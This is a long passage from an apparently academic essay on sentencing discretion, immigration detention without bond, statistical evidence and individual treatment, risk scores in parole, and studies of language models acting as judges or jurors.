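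Fifteen years later the Court refused to extend this reasoning to prison sentences. Michigan law required life without parole for Ronald Harmelin, who had possessed 672 grams of cocaine and had no earlier felony conviction. In *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991), five justices upheld the sentence. Scalia wrote for them that death differs in kind from every other penalty, since a legislature or a governor can still shorten a prison term. That explains why a capital defendant should get more individual attention than Harmelin, but it hardly explains why Harmelin should get none. A year later, Michigan's supreme court struck down the same penalty under the state constitution. In *Miller v. Alabama* (2012), the US Supreme Court barred mandatory life without parole for people who were under 18 at the time of the crime, but a legislature may still fix a prison term by rule for most adults.

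### How much depends on the judge

Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in New York, argued against discretion in *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order* (1973). Federal statutes then often let a judge choose any sentence from probation to decades in prison. The judge did not have to give reasons, and the defendant had almost no prospect of appealing the length. Frankel wanted a commission to write sentencing rules and weight the relevant factors, and he suggested that computers might help judges think in an orderly way.

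A year later, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge tested his complaint in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*. They sent fifty federal judges identical files from real cases and asked what sentence each would impose. In an extortion case, the answers ran from three years in prison to twenty years and a $65,000 fine. In 16 of 20 cases, the judges disagreed on whether the defendant should go to prison. The extremes exaggerate the typical gap, because a group of fifty judges will usually include one who is very harsh and one who is very lenient. The judges also never met the defendants. But since they all read the same files, differences between the crimes can't explain why their sentences varied.

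Congress created Frankel's commission in 1984, and its Sentencing Guidelines took effect in 1987. The judge works out an offence level from 1 to 43 and puts the defendant's criminal history into one of six categories. A table then gives the sentencing range for that combination. At level 20, for example, the range is 33 to 41 months for someone with little or no record and 70 to 87 months for someone in the highest category. Judges could sentence outside the range only in limited circumstances.

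The Guidelines seem to have made judges' sentences somewhat more alike. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (1999), by James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith, compared judges in the same courthouse, where random assignment gives each judge a similar mix of cases. The average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months, before the Guidelines and by about 11%, or 3.9 months, afterwards. That is a fairly modest gain for such a detailed system, and it leaves out any new disparity between prosecutors, whose choice of charge now had more influence on the sentence.

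The Supreme Court ended the mandatory Guidelines in *United States v. Booker* (2005) to protect the right to a jury trial, not because it thought discretion was fairer. The jury's findings about Freddie Booker's crack cocaine put the top of his Guidelines range just under 22 years. The judge then found that he had dealt in much more of the drug and sentenced him to 30. The Court held that a jury must find any fact, other than a previous conviction, that raises the maximum in this way. It kept the rest of the system by making the Guidelines advisory, so judges must still calculate the range but may depart from it. In *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014), Crystal Yang found that sentencing differences between judges had roughly doubled since *Booker*.

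The most famous evidence against human judges is weaker than its reputation suggests. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso, examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli judges, mostly on parole. The rate of favourable rulings began each session at about 65%, fell almost to zero and returned to its starting level after a meal break. Legal writers still cite the study, as *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) does in a footnote on variation in judging. But Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied within months that the order of cases wasn't random. Prisoners without lawyers tended to come last before a break, and they won about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with lawyers. Danziger and his colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they took lawyers into account. Andreas Glöckner's *The Irrational Hungry Judge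 Effect Revisited* (2016) then used simulations to show that, because favourable rulings take longer, a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break would produce much of the drop without being hungry or unfair. Hunger may have some effect, but the study can't show that it is large.

Better evidence comes from *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles* (2018), in which Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan found that juvenile court judges in Louisiana gave longer sentences in the week after the state's leading college football team unexpectedly lost. The extra time, which fell mainly on Black defendants, cannot be defended as a good use of discretion.

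*Man and machine* (2026), a review of work on algorithms and judges, reports that stricter bail judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk. If judges differed only in how much risk they accept, a stricter judge would detain everyone a lenient judge detains, plus the next riskiest people. So the judges disagree about who is dangerous as well as about how much risk to accept.

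### Immigration detention without a bond hearing

The largest current dispute over a detention rule in the United States is about immigration. In *Demore v. Kim* (2003), the Supreme Court considered a law that requires the government to detain noncitizens with certain convictions while it tries to deport them. Hyung Joon Kim, a lawful permanent resident who came from South Korea as a child, argued that he should at least get a hearing on whether he was dangerous or likely to flee. Five justices disagreed, citing evidence before Congress that more than a fifth of such people failed to appear for their deportation hearings when released. They also reasoned that the detention would be brief.

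If a fifth fail to appear, most do appear, so the rule detained far more people than was necessary to secure attendance. The Court accepted that partly because it believed that detention lasted about five months when someone appealed. A short detention may be tolerable for the sake of a simple rule, but in 2016 the government admitted that its figures were wrong and that detention in those cases had averaged 382 days, more than twice as long as the justices had thought.

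In July 2025 the Trump administration extended mandatory detention to a far larger group, covering anyone who entered the country without inspection, however long ago. It relies on another part of the immigration law, which requires detention of people "seeking admission." For almost thirty years officials had used that provision mainly at the border, and people arrested inside the country could usually ask an immigration judge for bond. The administration has a textual argument, since the statute classes people who entered without inspection as "applicants" for admission. Opponents reply that someone who has lived in the country for twenty years isn't seeking to enter it.

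Ricardo Aparecido Barbosa da Cunha crossed the southern border more than twenty years ago, according to Talking Points Memo's *Hundreds of Judges Found Trump’s Mass Detention Scheme Unlawful*. He owns a small construction business and has two children who are US citizens and no criminal record. Immigration agents arrested him on his way to work in September 2025, and he got out in October after a federal judge ordered a bond hearing. The detention policy denies people like him that hearing, where a judge would consider whether they would flee or hurt anyone.

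Nine federal appeals courts have rejected the policy and two, the Fifth and Eighth Circuits, have accepted it. On 1 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeal in Barbosa da Cunha's case. The Korea Times' *US Supreme Court to review indefinite immigrant detention* (2026) reports that the Court is expected to hear argument early in 2027 and decide by the end of June. The government was holding 66,000 people in immigration detention in July 2026. Law360's *Justices To Review Bond For Detained Noncitizens* reports that, in a separate case, the Court will decide whether people in Kim's position, whose convictions make detention mandatory, should get a hearing once their detention has become unreasonably long.

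The no-bond rule has mostly moved individual hearings to more expensive courts, though people often defend rules because they save the cost of such hearings. Detainees who can't ask an immigration judge for bond ask a federal judge to rule that their detention is unlawful, usually one by one because the law bars class-wide injunctions. The law professor Steve Vladeck reports in *266. The Attorney General Jumps the Shark (Again)* that by 17 November 2026 Politico had counted more than 26,600 rulings on immigration detention since the policy began, and that the government had lost about 83% of them. Not all of those cases concern the no-bond policy, though most of the government's losses do.

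The rulings also vary by judge. Eight judges account for about a third of the government's wins, and the judges appointed in Trump's second term have sided with it in more than 60% of their cases. The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court grants review of Trump administration’s mandatory detention policy for immigrants* (2026) quotes the government's lawyers complaining of an "unworkable patchwork". A Supreme Court decision should settle what the phrase means and end much of this variation. Until then, judges can still disagree about what the rule is, even though it leaves no discretion about the person.

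### Mercy

Some people defend discretion because it leaves room for mercy. The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy described a problem with this defense in *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), written with Jean Hampton. If a judge is lenient because the full facts show that an offender deserves less punishment, the leniency is justice rather than mercy. If the offender deserves the full punishment, a lenient judge seems to be failing at her job. Unlike a private lender who forgives a debt owed to her, the judge gives away something that belongs to the public.

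Martha Nussbaum took a more generous view in *Equity and Mercy* (1993). She connected Aristotle's equity with the habit of looking closely at a person's life, including the poverty or violence that shaped it, and thought that this habit usually makes people gentler. Much of what people call mercy in parole hearings is of this kind. When a board frees a sick old man because he is no longer dangerous, its reason would apply to anyone like him, and he can ask for release on that ground.

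Pure mercy is harder to defend. Suppose two prisoners committed the same crime and are alike in age, illness and conduct, and neither has a right to release. A board frees one of them because his voice reminded a member of her brother. The other prisoner has a complaint, because the board used public power to favour someone else for a reason that shouldn't count. But sending the freed man back to his cell would do nothing for the one still inside. Freeing both men, or making the board give its reasons, would answer the complaint better than abolishing the board's power to free anyone.

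That answer is less persuasive when the favours follow a pattern. If a board regularly takes pity on prisoners who resemble its members, equal treatment may require taking away its discretion, even though some people who deserve release will then stay in prison. A legislature can keep part of the benefit by writing leniency into a rule, such as parole at 75 for anyone who has served ten years. That rule would not cover a dying man of 74, so someone, perhaps the governor, would still need authority to decide his case.

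### Where machines fit

A risk score with fixed weights and a fixed cut-off is a rule, even if applying it takes a lot of arithmetic. The same recorded facts always produce the same band, and unrecorded facts can't change it, so the score leaves no room for equity. It is also harder for a prisoner to check than an ordinary rule, because he can count three clean years himself but can't add up a dozen weighted facts in his head.

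Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argued that programmers routinely alter legal rules when they translate them into code, although they have no authority to make policy and the changes don't go through the public comment that a new regulation would. Her main example was Colorado's welfare benefits system, whose programmers had encoded more than 900 incorrect rules. She also warned that agencies would come to prefer crude policies because nuanced ones are hard to automate. She cites a legal services worker who said that technology staff in Massachusetts had talked officials out of benefits policies that would be expensive to code.

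Even a careful programmer has to make choices when turning a rule into code. Louisiana, for example, requires three years without a major disciplinary offence. The programmer must decide whether to count the three years from the date the prisoner broke the rule or the date a disciplinary board found him guilty, and what to do if his appeal is still pending. A clerk might ask a lawyer about an odd case when it comes up, but the programmer has to answer every such question before the first case arrives.

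Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, tested how far such choices diverge when AI systems make them. They had nine language models turn ten provisions of European law into trees of yes-or-no conditions, then used a logic solver to list the combinations of facts on which any two trees gave different results. Trees that looked very similar still disagreed in many cases. For example, the models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits the police from using a system that sorts people by race based on biometric data, a point on which legal commentators are also divided. So some of these disagreements came from real uncertainty in the law, which each tree resolves one way without showing that the point is disputed.

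Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett are more hopeful. In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), they expected that once machines could make predictions easily, lawmakers could state only an aim and leave the machines to work out a precise instruction for each situation. Each driver, for example, would see a speed limit on the dashboard suited to the weather, the traffic and her own experience, instead of being bound by one fixed limit or a duty to drive reasonably. Such a law would be as clear as a rule and as well fitted to the facts as a standard, so nobody would need exceptions.

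For detention, the obvious problem is a shortage of data. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a prisoner can combine in 1,048,576 ways, but Louisiana State University's researchers had records of only about 100,000 released prisoners, fewer than one for every ten combinations. For most combinations, a system would have to guess from people who differ in some respect, which brings back over- and under-inclusion. More data would help with common cases, but less with the unusual ones that worried Aristotle, because those have the fewest precedents. Someone must also choose the system's aim, including how many harmless people the state may detain to prevent one crime. Unlike a driver, who needs to know her speed limit only when she reaches the road, a prisoner needs to know years ahead what will count for parole.

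Unlike a risk score, a language model can read a whole file, take in a fact that no programmer listed, and apply a word such as "reasonable". It can be asked to exercise the kind of judgment that discretion involves, but it doesn't have discretion in the sense of an official's authority unless a state grants it.

In the first well-known test, described in *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o followed precedent more closely than human judges did. The researchers gave it a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, and rewording the instructions didn't make the model decide more like them.

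According to *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* on the legal blog Lawtee, a later experiment by the same pair asked GPT-5 and 61 federal judges which state's law applied to a car accident. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the model made none. Posner doubts that this makes it a better judge. In the April 2026 lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out that law students are rigid in the same way and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. But his objection works only if the judges' departures from the law were wise. An appeal court isn't supposed to reverse a conviction because the defendant seems nice, and neither experiment shows that the judges who responded to sympathy reached better results.

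Sentencing is a better test because the law there usually requires judges to weigh the circumstances. In *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave current models 128 real criminal cases from a collection covering 18 countries, along with possible statutes and comparable precedents. Lawyers had written three judgments for each case: the court's own, one that applied the statute regardless of circumstances, and one that argued from the story without proper legal support. The researchers measured which of the three each model's outcome was closest to.

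GPT-5.6 was closest to the court's decision in 120 of the 128 cases. Seven of its eight misses were closest to the rigid judgment, as were 39 of the 53 misses across the four commercial models. Three smaller open models more often erred towards unsupported arguments. The best models now seem to weigh circumstances much as courts do, but with some bias towards the statute's default. The test can't show more than that because it treats the court's decision as the right answer, so a model that copied an unjust sentence would score well. The cases were also real and public, so a model might have read about some of them in training, even though the team changed the names and withheld the results.

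Models given fewer facts can turn a standard into something like a rule. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models and 500 people for numbers in 25 legal situations, including how many days the government can detain an immigrant in order to deport them. About half of the people gave the number they thought reasonable, as the models did, and the rest gave an ideal one. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but varied much less, and the models sometimes treated a flexible standard as if it had one fixed answer. Their answers also tended to favour the government and corporations. Since the questions gave no details of a case and the models had to reply with a bare number, the results are better evidence of the models' starting assumptions than of how they would decide after a hearing.

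A defendant's statement can also make some models harsher and others more lenient. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) reports a simulation in which models acted as jurors and chose a charge before and after reading the defendant's statement. On 25 of the cases, the statement made Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 harsher on average and GPT-5 Mini more lenient. Twelve people without legal training also became somewhat harsher. The samples are small and the cases are artificial, but the gap between models resembles the disagreement among the fifty judges who were given identical files. A state that used a single model in every court would largely remove that kind of variation. But if that model tended to be harsher after reading defendants' statements, no defendant would have a chance of being assigned a different one.

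## Being judged as an individual and not as one of a group

Statisticians derive a prisoner's risk score from what other people did. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, breaks the inference into steps: a prisoner has certain features; x per cent of past prisoners with those features reoffended; so officials should be about x per cent confident that he will reoffend. None of these steps refers to his own plans or decisions, and critics complain that such reasoning makes it a crime to belong to a reference class, the group with which the statistician compares him. Lawyers and philosophers have mostly tested this complaint on invented cases about guilt.

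### The prison yard and the gatecrashers

The law professor Charles Nesson imagined a case in which twenty-five prisoners are in an enclosed yard. Twenty-four of them join in murdering a guard while the other hides in a shed. Nobody can tell afterwards who hid, and a prosecutor charges one prisoner at random. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, puts the chance that this prisoner is guilty at 96%.

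In an example from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, a thousand people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. The organisers sue one spectator, picked at random, for the price of a ticket. A civil court only has to find that a claim is more likely true than not, and the chance that this man didn't pay is 50.1%. If that is enough, the organisers could win against all thousand spectators, including the 499 who paid. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) uses a version in which only ten people bought tickets. The chance of guilt is then 99%, and convicting a spectator on that basis alone still seems wrong.

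Most people share this reluctance. The philosopher Ross notes that psychologists call it the Wells effect, after experiments that Gary Wells published in 1992. It is puzzling because courts accept other evidence that is no more reliable than statistics. If a bus causes an accident, a court may find against the Blue Bus Company because a witness who is right about 70% of the time says the bus was one of theirs. If the only evidence is that the company owns 70% of the buses in the area, the court usually won't find against it, although the chance of a mistake is the same.

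People are sometimes right to refuse to convict on a statistic because it doesn't mean what it seems to. In *People v. Collins* (1968), a California prosecutor claimed that only one couple in twelve million would match the description of two robbers. Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) explains the mistake with a similar case. If one man in ten million fits a killer's description, a hundred men in a billion fit it. Without other evidence, the chance that the defendant is the killer is only 1%.

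Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, also questions whether the standard examples specify what the statistics are evidence of. A real charge must specify what the prisoner did, and counting the people in a yard won't show whether he struck the guard, held him down or kept watch.

But Krauss (2022), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, argues that statistical evidence should be enough to convict when the charge is clear and the arithmetic is sound. Refusing to convict anyone in the yard frees 24 murderers to protect one innocent man. Even William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer doesn't obviously support freeing 24.

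### Why the numbers don't seem enough

Thomson's explanation is that the evidence lacks the right causal connection to the crime. In her example, a taxi forces Mrs Smith off the road at night. She can't see its colour, but Red Cab ran six of every ten taxis in town. If the taxi was red, that would explain why a witness said it looked red. If Red Cab had given its drivers a party that became a drunken brawl, that would explain why one of them was weaving across the road. The company's share of the town's taxis neither caused the accident nor resulted from it.

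Thomson describes a case in which two men, Tice and Simonson, independently shoot at a third. One pellet kills him, and 95 of the 100 pellets came from Tice's gun. She thinks a jury that convicts Tice of murder because of that ratio is right only by luck, even if his pellet was the fatal one. She compares the jury to someone who says he knows a friend's lottery ticket will lose merely because so many tickets were sold. She doesn't claim that causal evidence is always more reliable, but since a verdict leads to punishment, she thinks jurors should believe they have facts that guarantee guilt in the case before them. Statistics can supply such facts. For example, if a firm's workforce differs sharply in race from the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both the figures and its refusal to hire a particular applicant.

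But jurors can't tell when they have a guarantee. If they believe a witness who is wrong three times in ten, they also need some luck to be right. Thomson replies that jurors can be more or less sure of having a guarantee, and that statistics may make them sure. An innocent defendant might then reasonably prefer a court that relied on good odds to one that relied on an uncertain guarantee. Courts don't always require a causal link to the individual case either. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (2025) points out that they accept statistics in suits over poisonous substances. If 30 exposed workers develop a disease that would normally affect 10, a court may treat each worker's illness as probably due to the exposure, though nobody can say which 20 the substance harmed.

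Enoch and his co-authors start from sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably not have named Blue Bus, but Blue Bus would still have owned 70% of the buses. If a spectator at the rodeo had bought a ticket, he would still have been convicted based on the number of gatecrashers.

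Enoch and colleagues offer this as an explanation of the reluctance, but deny that it justifies the law. They ask readers to choose between two criminal justice systems for their children, one that convicts only on sensitive evidence and one that convicts fewer innocent people. They say choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism about knowledge. They instead defend the law by appealing to incentives, building on Chris Sanchirico's work on evidence of character.

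Suppose a rodeo ticket costs $20 and gatecrashers must pay $100. If the court finds against everyone whenever most of the crowd hasn't paid, a fan who expects a dishonest crowd will owe $100 whether or not she buys a ticket, so buying one costs her another $20. If the court relies on a camera that is right 95% of the time, buying a ticket cuts her expected penalty from $95 to $5. Evidence that depends on her own behavior gives her a reason to behave well.

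This is a good reason for a general policy, but it doesn't explain the whole reaction. If a riot were so unusual that no prisoner could have planned around the rules of evidence, convicting one on the 96% figure would barely affect anyone's incentives, and it would seem just as wrong. Michael Pardo argues that safety, roughly whether a finding could easily have been mistaken, should matter in law instead of sensitivity. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) doubt that safety matters here.

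The philosopher Sarah Moss thinks that legal proof requires knowledge. To know that the defendant is guilty, a juror must be able to rule out that he is an exception, such as the man in the shed. The juror can't do this from the count of prisoners, because the count includes the exception, but could do it from the testimony of a witness who saw the defendant strike the guard. Moss also thinks people have a moral duty, which she calls the rule of consideration, to keep in mind that someone may be an exception to a generalisation about people like him.

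Smartt (2020), in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, objects that her account of legal proof depends crucially on this duty. If so, the account comes close to assuming what it needed to explain, namely that a person has a moral claim against being treated as a typical member of a group. It is also not obvious why a juror must consider that the prisoner may be the one who hid, but need not consider that the witness may be making one of his usual mistakes.

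### From guilt to prediction

Geddes observes in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that criminal law calls for predictions at almost every stage, including bail, sentencing and parole. A future crime has left none of the witnesses or traces that a past crime can leave, so the state could hardly predict anything if it could never rely on how similar people behaved.

Thomson's test still helps to separate some predictors from others. A prisoner's written threat to kill his former wife is evidence of an intention that could cause an attack. His age at first arrest probably won't cause anything, although whatever led to that arrest may still affect him. The test doesn't favour human judges over scoring systems, since a judge can rely on his age at first arrest and a scoring system could include the threat.

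The sensitivity test would exclude far more. A prisoner's record up to today is the same whether or not he is going to reoffend, so a parole panel that relies on it fails the test just as a score does. Moss's account excludes less than one might expect. A judge who detains someone because of a 40% risk claims to know only that the risk is 40%, not that he will offend, and Moss allows that people can know probabilities.

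American courts have applied the objection to some sentencing decisions, but those concerned past facts. Customs officers caught Charles Shonubi smuggling heroin, and a court held him responsible for eight trips. The trial judge first estimated the total by multiplying the amount from the last trip by eight. After the appeal court rejected this, prosecutors offered statistics about other couriers who had used the same method at the same airport. In *United States v. Shonubi* (1997), the appeal court rejected that estimate too, because the figures concerned drug trafficking in general rather than Shonubi. That reasoning can't simply be extended to parole, because parole depends on what a prisoner will do, and nobody can have specific evidence of that yet.

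So when officials are predicting risk rather than deciding guilt, the complaint has to be less about the evidence and more about what they may do to someone because of that risk.

### What the right might protect

Jorgensen asks what people mean when they claim a right to be treated as individuals. They can't simply mean a right to personal treatment, because an algorithm with many inputs can tailor a sentence more closely than a judge with a few broad categories. Many philosophers appeal to respect for autonomy. Ronald Dworkin wrote in 1977 that detaining someone on a prediction, however accurate, "denies his claim to equal respect as an individual". Antony Duff thinks the state must presume people harmless until their own criminal conduct shows otherwise. Jorgensen finds this view attractive but points out that it doesn't explain what is wrong with using a risk score after a conviction,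 when the presumption no longer applies.

Her own answer is that people have a right to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of public law. A policy must be justifiable to each person under it, so a general fall in crime can't by itself justify what the state does to one man. Wrongdoing by other people in his group doesn't weaken his claim against bearing extra costs. From this she draws three conditions on any fact that officials use as a predictor:

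- People must be able to control it, and to have a real chance of avoiding it.
- The state must be open about using it, so that people can act accordingly and criticise the choice.
- Any extra burden that people can't avoid must bring greater benefits to the same people who bear it.

These conditions rule out age, sex and race, along with neighbourhood, income, schooling and having friends with arrest records. Jorgensen doubts that a useful score for street crime could meet them. She is more hopeful about financial crime, where the people under suspicion are usually better off and extra scrutiny does them less harm. The conditions also count against some decisions that involve no prediction, such as cash bail. It leaves the poorest defendants in jail, since a typical bail of $10,000 is about eight months' income for someone who can't pay it.

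If a risk score may use only facts that people can control, it must ignore age and treat a 70-year-old prisoner like a 25-year-old with the same record. Since people usually commit fewer crimes as they get older, this would overstate the older prisoner's risk. Jorgensen reports that, in one comparison, birthdate and number of previous convictions together predicted rearrest better than a commercial tool that can use up to 137 facts. A state that ignores age would therefore detain some harmless people whom it could have identified as harmless.

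She is also wary of using low scores only to release people, because this would favour prisoners with advantages and those left inside might have too little political influence to get further reform. That may be true of some reforms, but Theortric Givens, whose low score helped him get out of Angola prison, could reasonably ask why he should have stayed there to help other prisoners attract attention.

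The condition about burdens is stricter still. A harmless man in a cell benefits very little when detention prevents crimes. Unless he gains in some other way, the condition seems to forbid detaining him on the basis of a prediction, whether a machine or a judge makes it. Jorgensen might accept that, but she would then be objecting to preventive detention in general.

### Whether all judgement generalises

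Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that human judges generalise too. A parole board member who trusts a remorseful prisoner is relying on a belief that remorseful people reoffend less. Even if she says she is looking only at the man in front of her, she needs some such belief to predict his behaviour from his tears. She is comparing him with people she has met or heard about, and they may be few and badly remembered.

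Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's *"We Are All Different"* (2011) considers whether treating someone as an individual might just mean using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics. On that view, a prisoner could object that his risk score left out relevant facts, such as his having completed drug treatment.

| Group | Prisoners | Would reoffend | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
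| Completed treatment | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Did not complete it | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Everyone | 100 | 40 | 40% |

Among 100 people, 40 of whom would do harm if released, a score that gives everyone a 40% risk is calibrated. A score that gives half of them 20% and the other half 60% can be calibrated too. If the state confines everyone above 30%, it will confine all 100 under the cruder score, including 60 who would do no harm. Under the finer score, it will free half of them and wrongly confine only 20. The cruder score's calibration therefore doesn't answer a man who complains that it ignored something important about him, such as the treatment he completed.

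A hearing can correct this, because the facts a prisoner supplies put him in a more accurate group. Jorgensen similarly says that officials should harm someone on the basis of their confidence only if it is resilient, meaning that new information would be unlikely to overturn it. A number based on a few recorded facts may change completely once someone learns more.

But using more relevant facts doesn't always treat a person better. Dancy (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, notes that parental neglect, domestic violence and the crimes of relatives can all raise a person's score. If individual treatment means using more of the relevant facts, and these facts improve the prediction, then adding them makes the decision more individual. A woman who stays in prison partly because her father neglected her is unlikely to agree. Her complaint is about which facts the state may hold against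 her, and it applies equally to a parole board that reasons from her childhood.

### Detaining people whom no court has convicted

The conflict is sharpest before trial, when the state can't say that the person deserves confinement. American law allows judges to detain some defendants because they are dangerous. *Dangerous Defendants* (Mayson, 2018) challenges the assumption that a pending charge makes such detention easier to justify.

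Imagine two brothers who each have a 20% chance of committing a violent crime in the next six months. The police have arrested one of them for shoplifting. Detaining a hundred people like him for six months would prevent 20 violent crimes and require 600 months of confinement, or 30 months for each crime prevented. The calculation is the same for a hundred people like his brother. An arrest can be evidence of danger, but the 20% estimate already includes that evidence.

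Mayson argues, roughly, that when the state restrains someone only to prevent future crime, the justification depends on the risk that person poses. A defendant is no more dangerous than an uncharged person who poses the same risk, and she finds no other clear constitutional, moral or practical difference between them. So the state may detain a defendant for dangerousness only if it could also detain an equally dangerous person who faces no charge. Since few people would let the police jail the uncharged brother because of his score, they should not let a judge jail the charged brother because of his.

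This doesn't affect other grounds for detention. If the first brother has threatened a witness in his own case, the state has a reason to hold him that doesn't apply to his brother.

One objection is that requiring a charge limits official power. Police who could detain anyone with a high score might search the whole population for dangerous people, whereas an arrest requires some evidence of a crime. When a charge is required, people can keep their liberty by obeying the law, which is the kind of control Jorgensen cares about. This is a strong reason not to detain the second brother but a weaker reason to detain the first, because he may be innocent of the shoplifting, in which case obeying the law didn't protect him.

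Another objection is that a judge who releases a dangerous man is responsible for what the man does in a way that the police are not responsible for what a stranger does. Ball (2020), in *The Peter Parker Problem*, accepts Mayson's reasoning and looks to psychology instead. His title refers to Spider-Man, who blames himself when a thief he let run past him kills his uncle. Judges may well fear that kind of blame. But the defendant is in the judge's power only because the police arrested him, and that doesn't make him any more dangerous.

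A government could also satisfy Mayson's principle by detaining more people who face no charge. Parity requires the same standard for both brothers but doesn't settle how high it should be. States already detain people who have done nothing wrong when they quarantine those with dangerous infections. Quarantine seems acceptable mainly when the danger is grave and the confinement short, and a 20% risk over six months falls far short of that for most people. Mayson's argument is valuable because it makes voters set the standard while imagining that it could apply to them.

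It applies less directly to parole. A court has convicted the prisoner and given him a term, so he isn't in the position of his law-abiding neighbour. Sabera argues in *Beyond “Fairness”* that punishing on a prediction still conflicts with negative retributivism, usually understood as the view that the state may never punish people more than they deserve. That view clearly forbids adding years to a deserved sentence because of a score. It less clearly forbids using a score to decide who leaves early, if the full term was deserved. The prisoner would then have to argue that the state is choosing unfairly among people it may lawfully hold.

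### Facts a person cannot change

One such argument is that a score based on a person's past gives no credit for reform. In *(Re)Individualizing Criminal Law*, Ravid (2026) worries that risk tools turn an autonomous individual into a predicted object. In Louisiana, officials told Calvin Alexander that he could do nothing to change his score.

Facts that a person can't change raise different moral problems depending on how they came about. A man who broke curfew in the 1990s chose to do so, even though he can't undo it now, whereas nobody chooses to have neglectful parents. Age at first arrest is in between, since it depends on what a boy did and on how closely the police watched his street. If Jorgensen's condition about control means that people must have been able to avoid a fact, she can allow officials to count the broken curfew. But she also says that people must be able to know in advance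 what officials will count. When Alexander broke the terms of his parole, he couldn't have known that a law passed in 2024 would bar release on the basis of a score that partly reflected those violations.

A fixed score already allows for the fact that some people change. If 60% of people with a certain record reoffend, the other 40% include people who reformed, and the rate would be higher without them. A reformed prisoner's score therefore reflects how often people like him reform, but not the fact that he has done so. The same is true of the man who completed treatment and got the same 40% as everyone else.

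A small change to the formula can make a large difference. In a logistic score, suppose a prisoner's past facts add up to 0.4, which gives a risk of about 60%, and the state releases people below 30%. If each year of good conduct subtracts 0.1, his risk after *n* years is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.4 - 0.1n)}}$$

He is still at about 48% after five years and falls below 30% after thirteen. If good conduct has no weight, he stays at 60% however long he behaves well. A score that counts good conduct may still be too harsh, but it gives him something to aim for.

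One argument for leaving such facts out is that prisoners might take classes and show remorse just to get a better score, while a thirty-year-old conviction can't be faked. Jorgensen answers that such gaming is a problem only if people can easily improve the indicator without improving what it is supposed to indicate. A prisoner who enters drug treatment merely to impress the authorities may still stop taking drugs. Rehearsed remorse is a weaker sign, so a state has better reason to ignore it.

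The case is harder when reform doesn't help to predict reoffending. Jorgensen reports that tools using only fixed facts outperformed those that added changeable ones, although some research on drug offenders found the opposite. If knowing that a prisoner completed a course doesn't improve the prediction, ignoring it won't cause extra false detentions, and he can't complain that the score is inaccurate. He might still object that he did everything the state asked of him. That complaint is strongest where the state tells prisoners that such work counts towards release, as Louisiana does.

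## Whether a person must make the decision

Many complaints about risk scores concern the facts they leave out, such as a prisoner's efforts to reform. Suppose a program took into account everything a good judge would and chose sentences just as well. In *Justice by Algorithm*, Isaac Taylor (2023) argues that a state would still lose something if its judges simply followed the program. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq (2020) doubts that people have a general right to have a human decide their case.

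### Judge Judy and Judge Joe

Taylor imagines two judges. Judge Judy weighs everything relevant and decides each sentence herself. Judge Joe consults ProTRACTOR, the Program that Really Accurately Calculates Threats or Retribution, which is exactly as good as Judy at finding the appropriate sentence. Joe is not legally required to follow it, but he always does, without ever using his own judgement.

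Few real judges are like Joe, but the extreme case lets us set aside the usual worry about mistakes. Taylor thought a program as good as ProTRACTOR might be a long way off, since it would have to weigh factors such as premeditation, motive and harm. That now looks less certain, given how often GPT-5.6's answers matched the courts' decisions in the JusticeAxis test.

The argument that Joe's courtroom lacks something runs roughly as follows:

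1. Sentencing should condemn offenders for their crimes, because this condemnation is valuable.
2. A sentence condemns someone only if a person who can speak for the community is responsible for that particular sentence.
3. Joe is not responsible for any particular sentence, because he always adopts the program's answer.
4. So unless somebody else is responsible for them, Joe's sentences condemn nobody, and something valuable is missing.

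The idea that punishment condemns comes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. A parking fine and a prison sentence both take something from a person, but only prison carries the community's disapproval. Feinberg thought that a state that left terrible crimes unpunished would seem to condone them. Taylor adds that victims' self-respect may depend on public condemnation, because it shows that their community takes their rights seriously. A judge also condemns through the length of a sentence. A judge who gives one robber eight years and another four conveys that the first robbery was worse.

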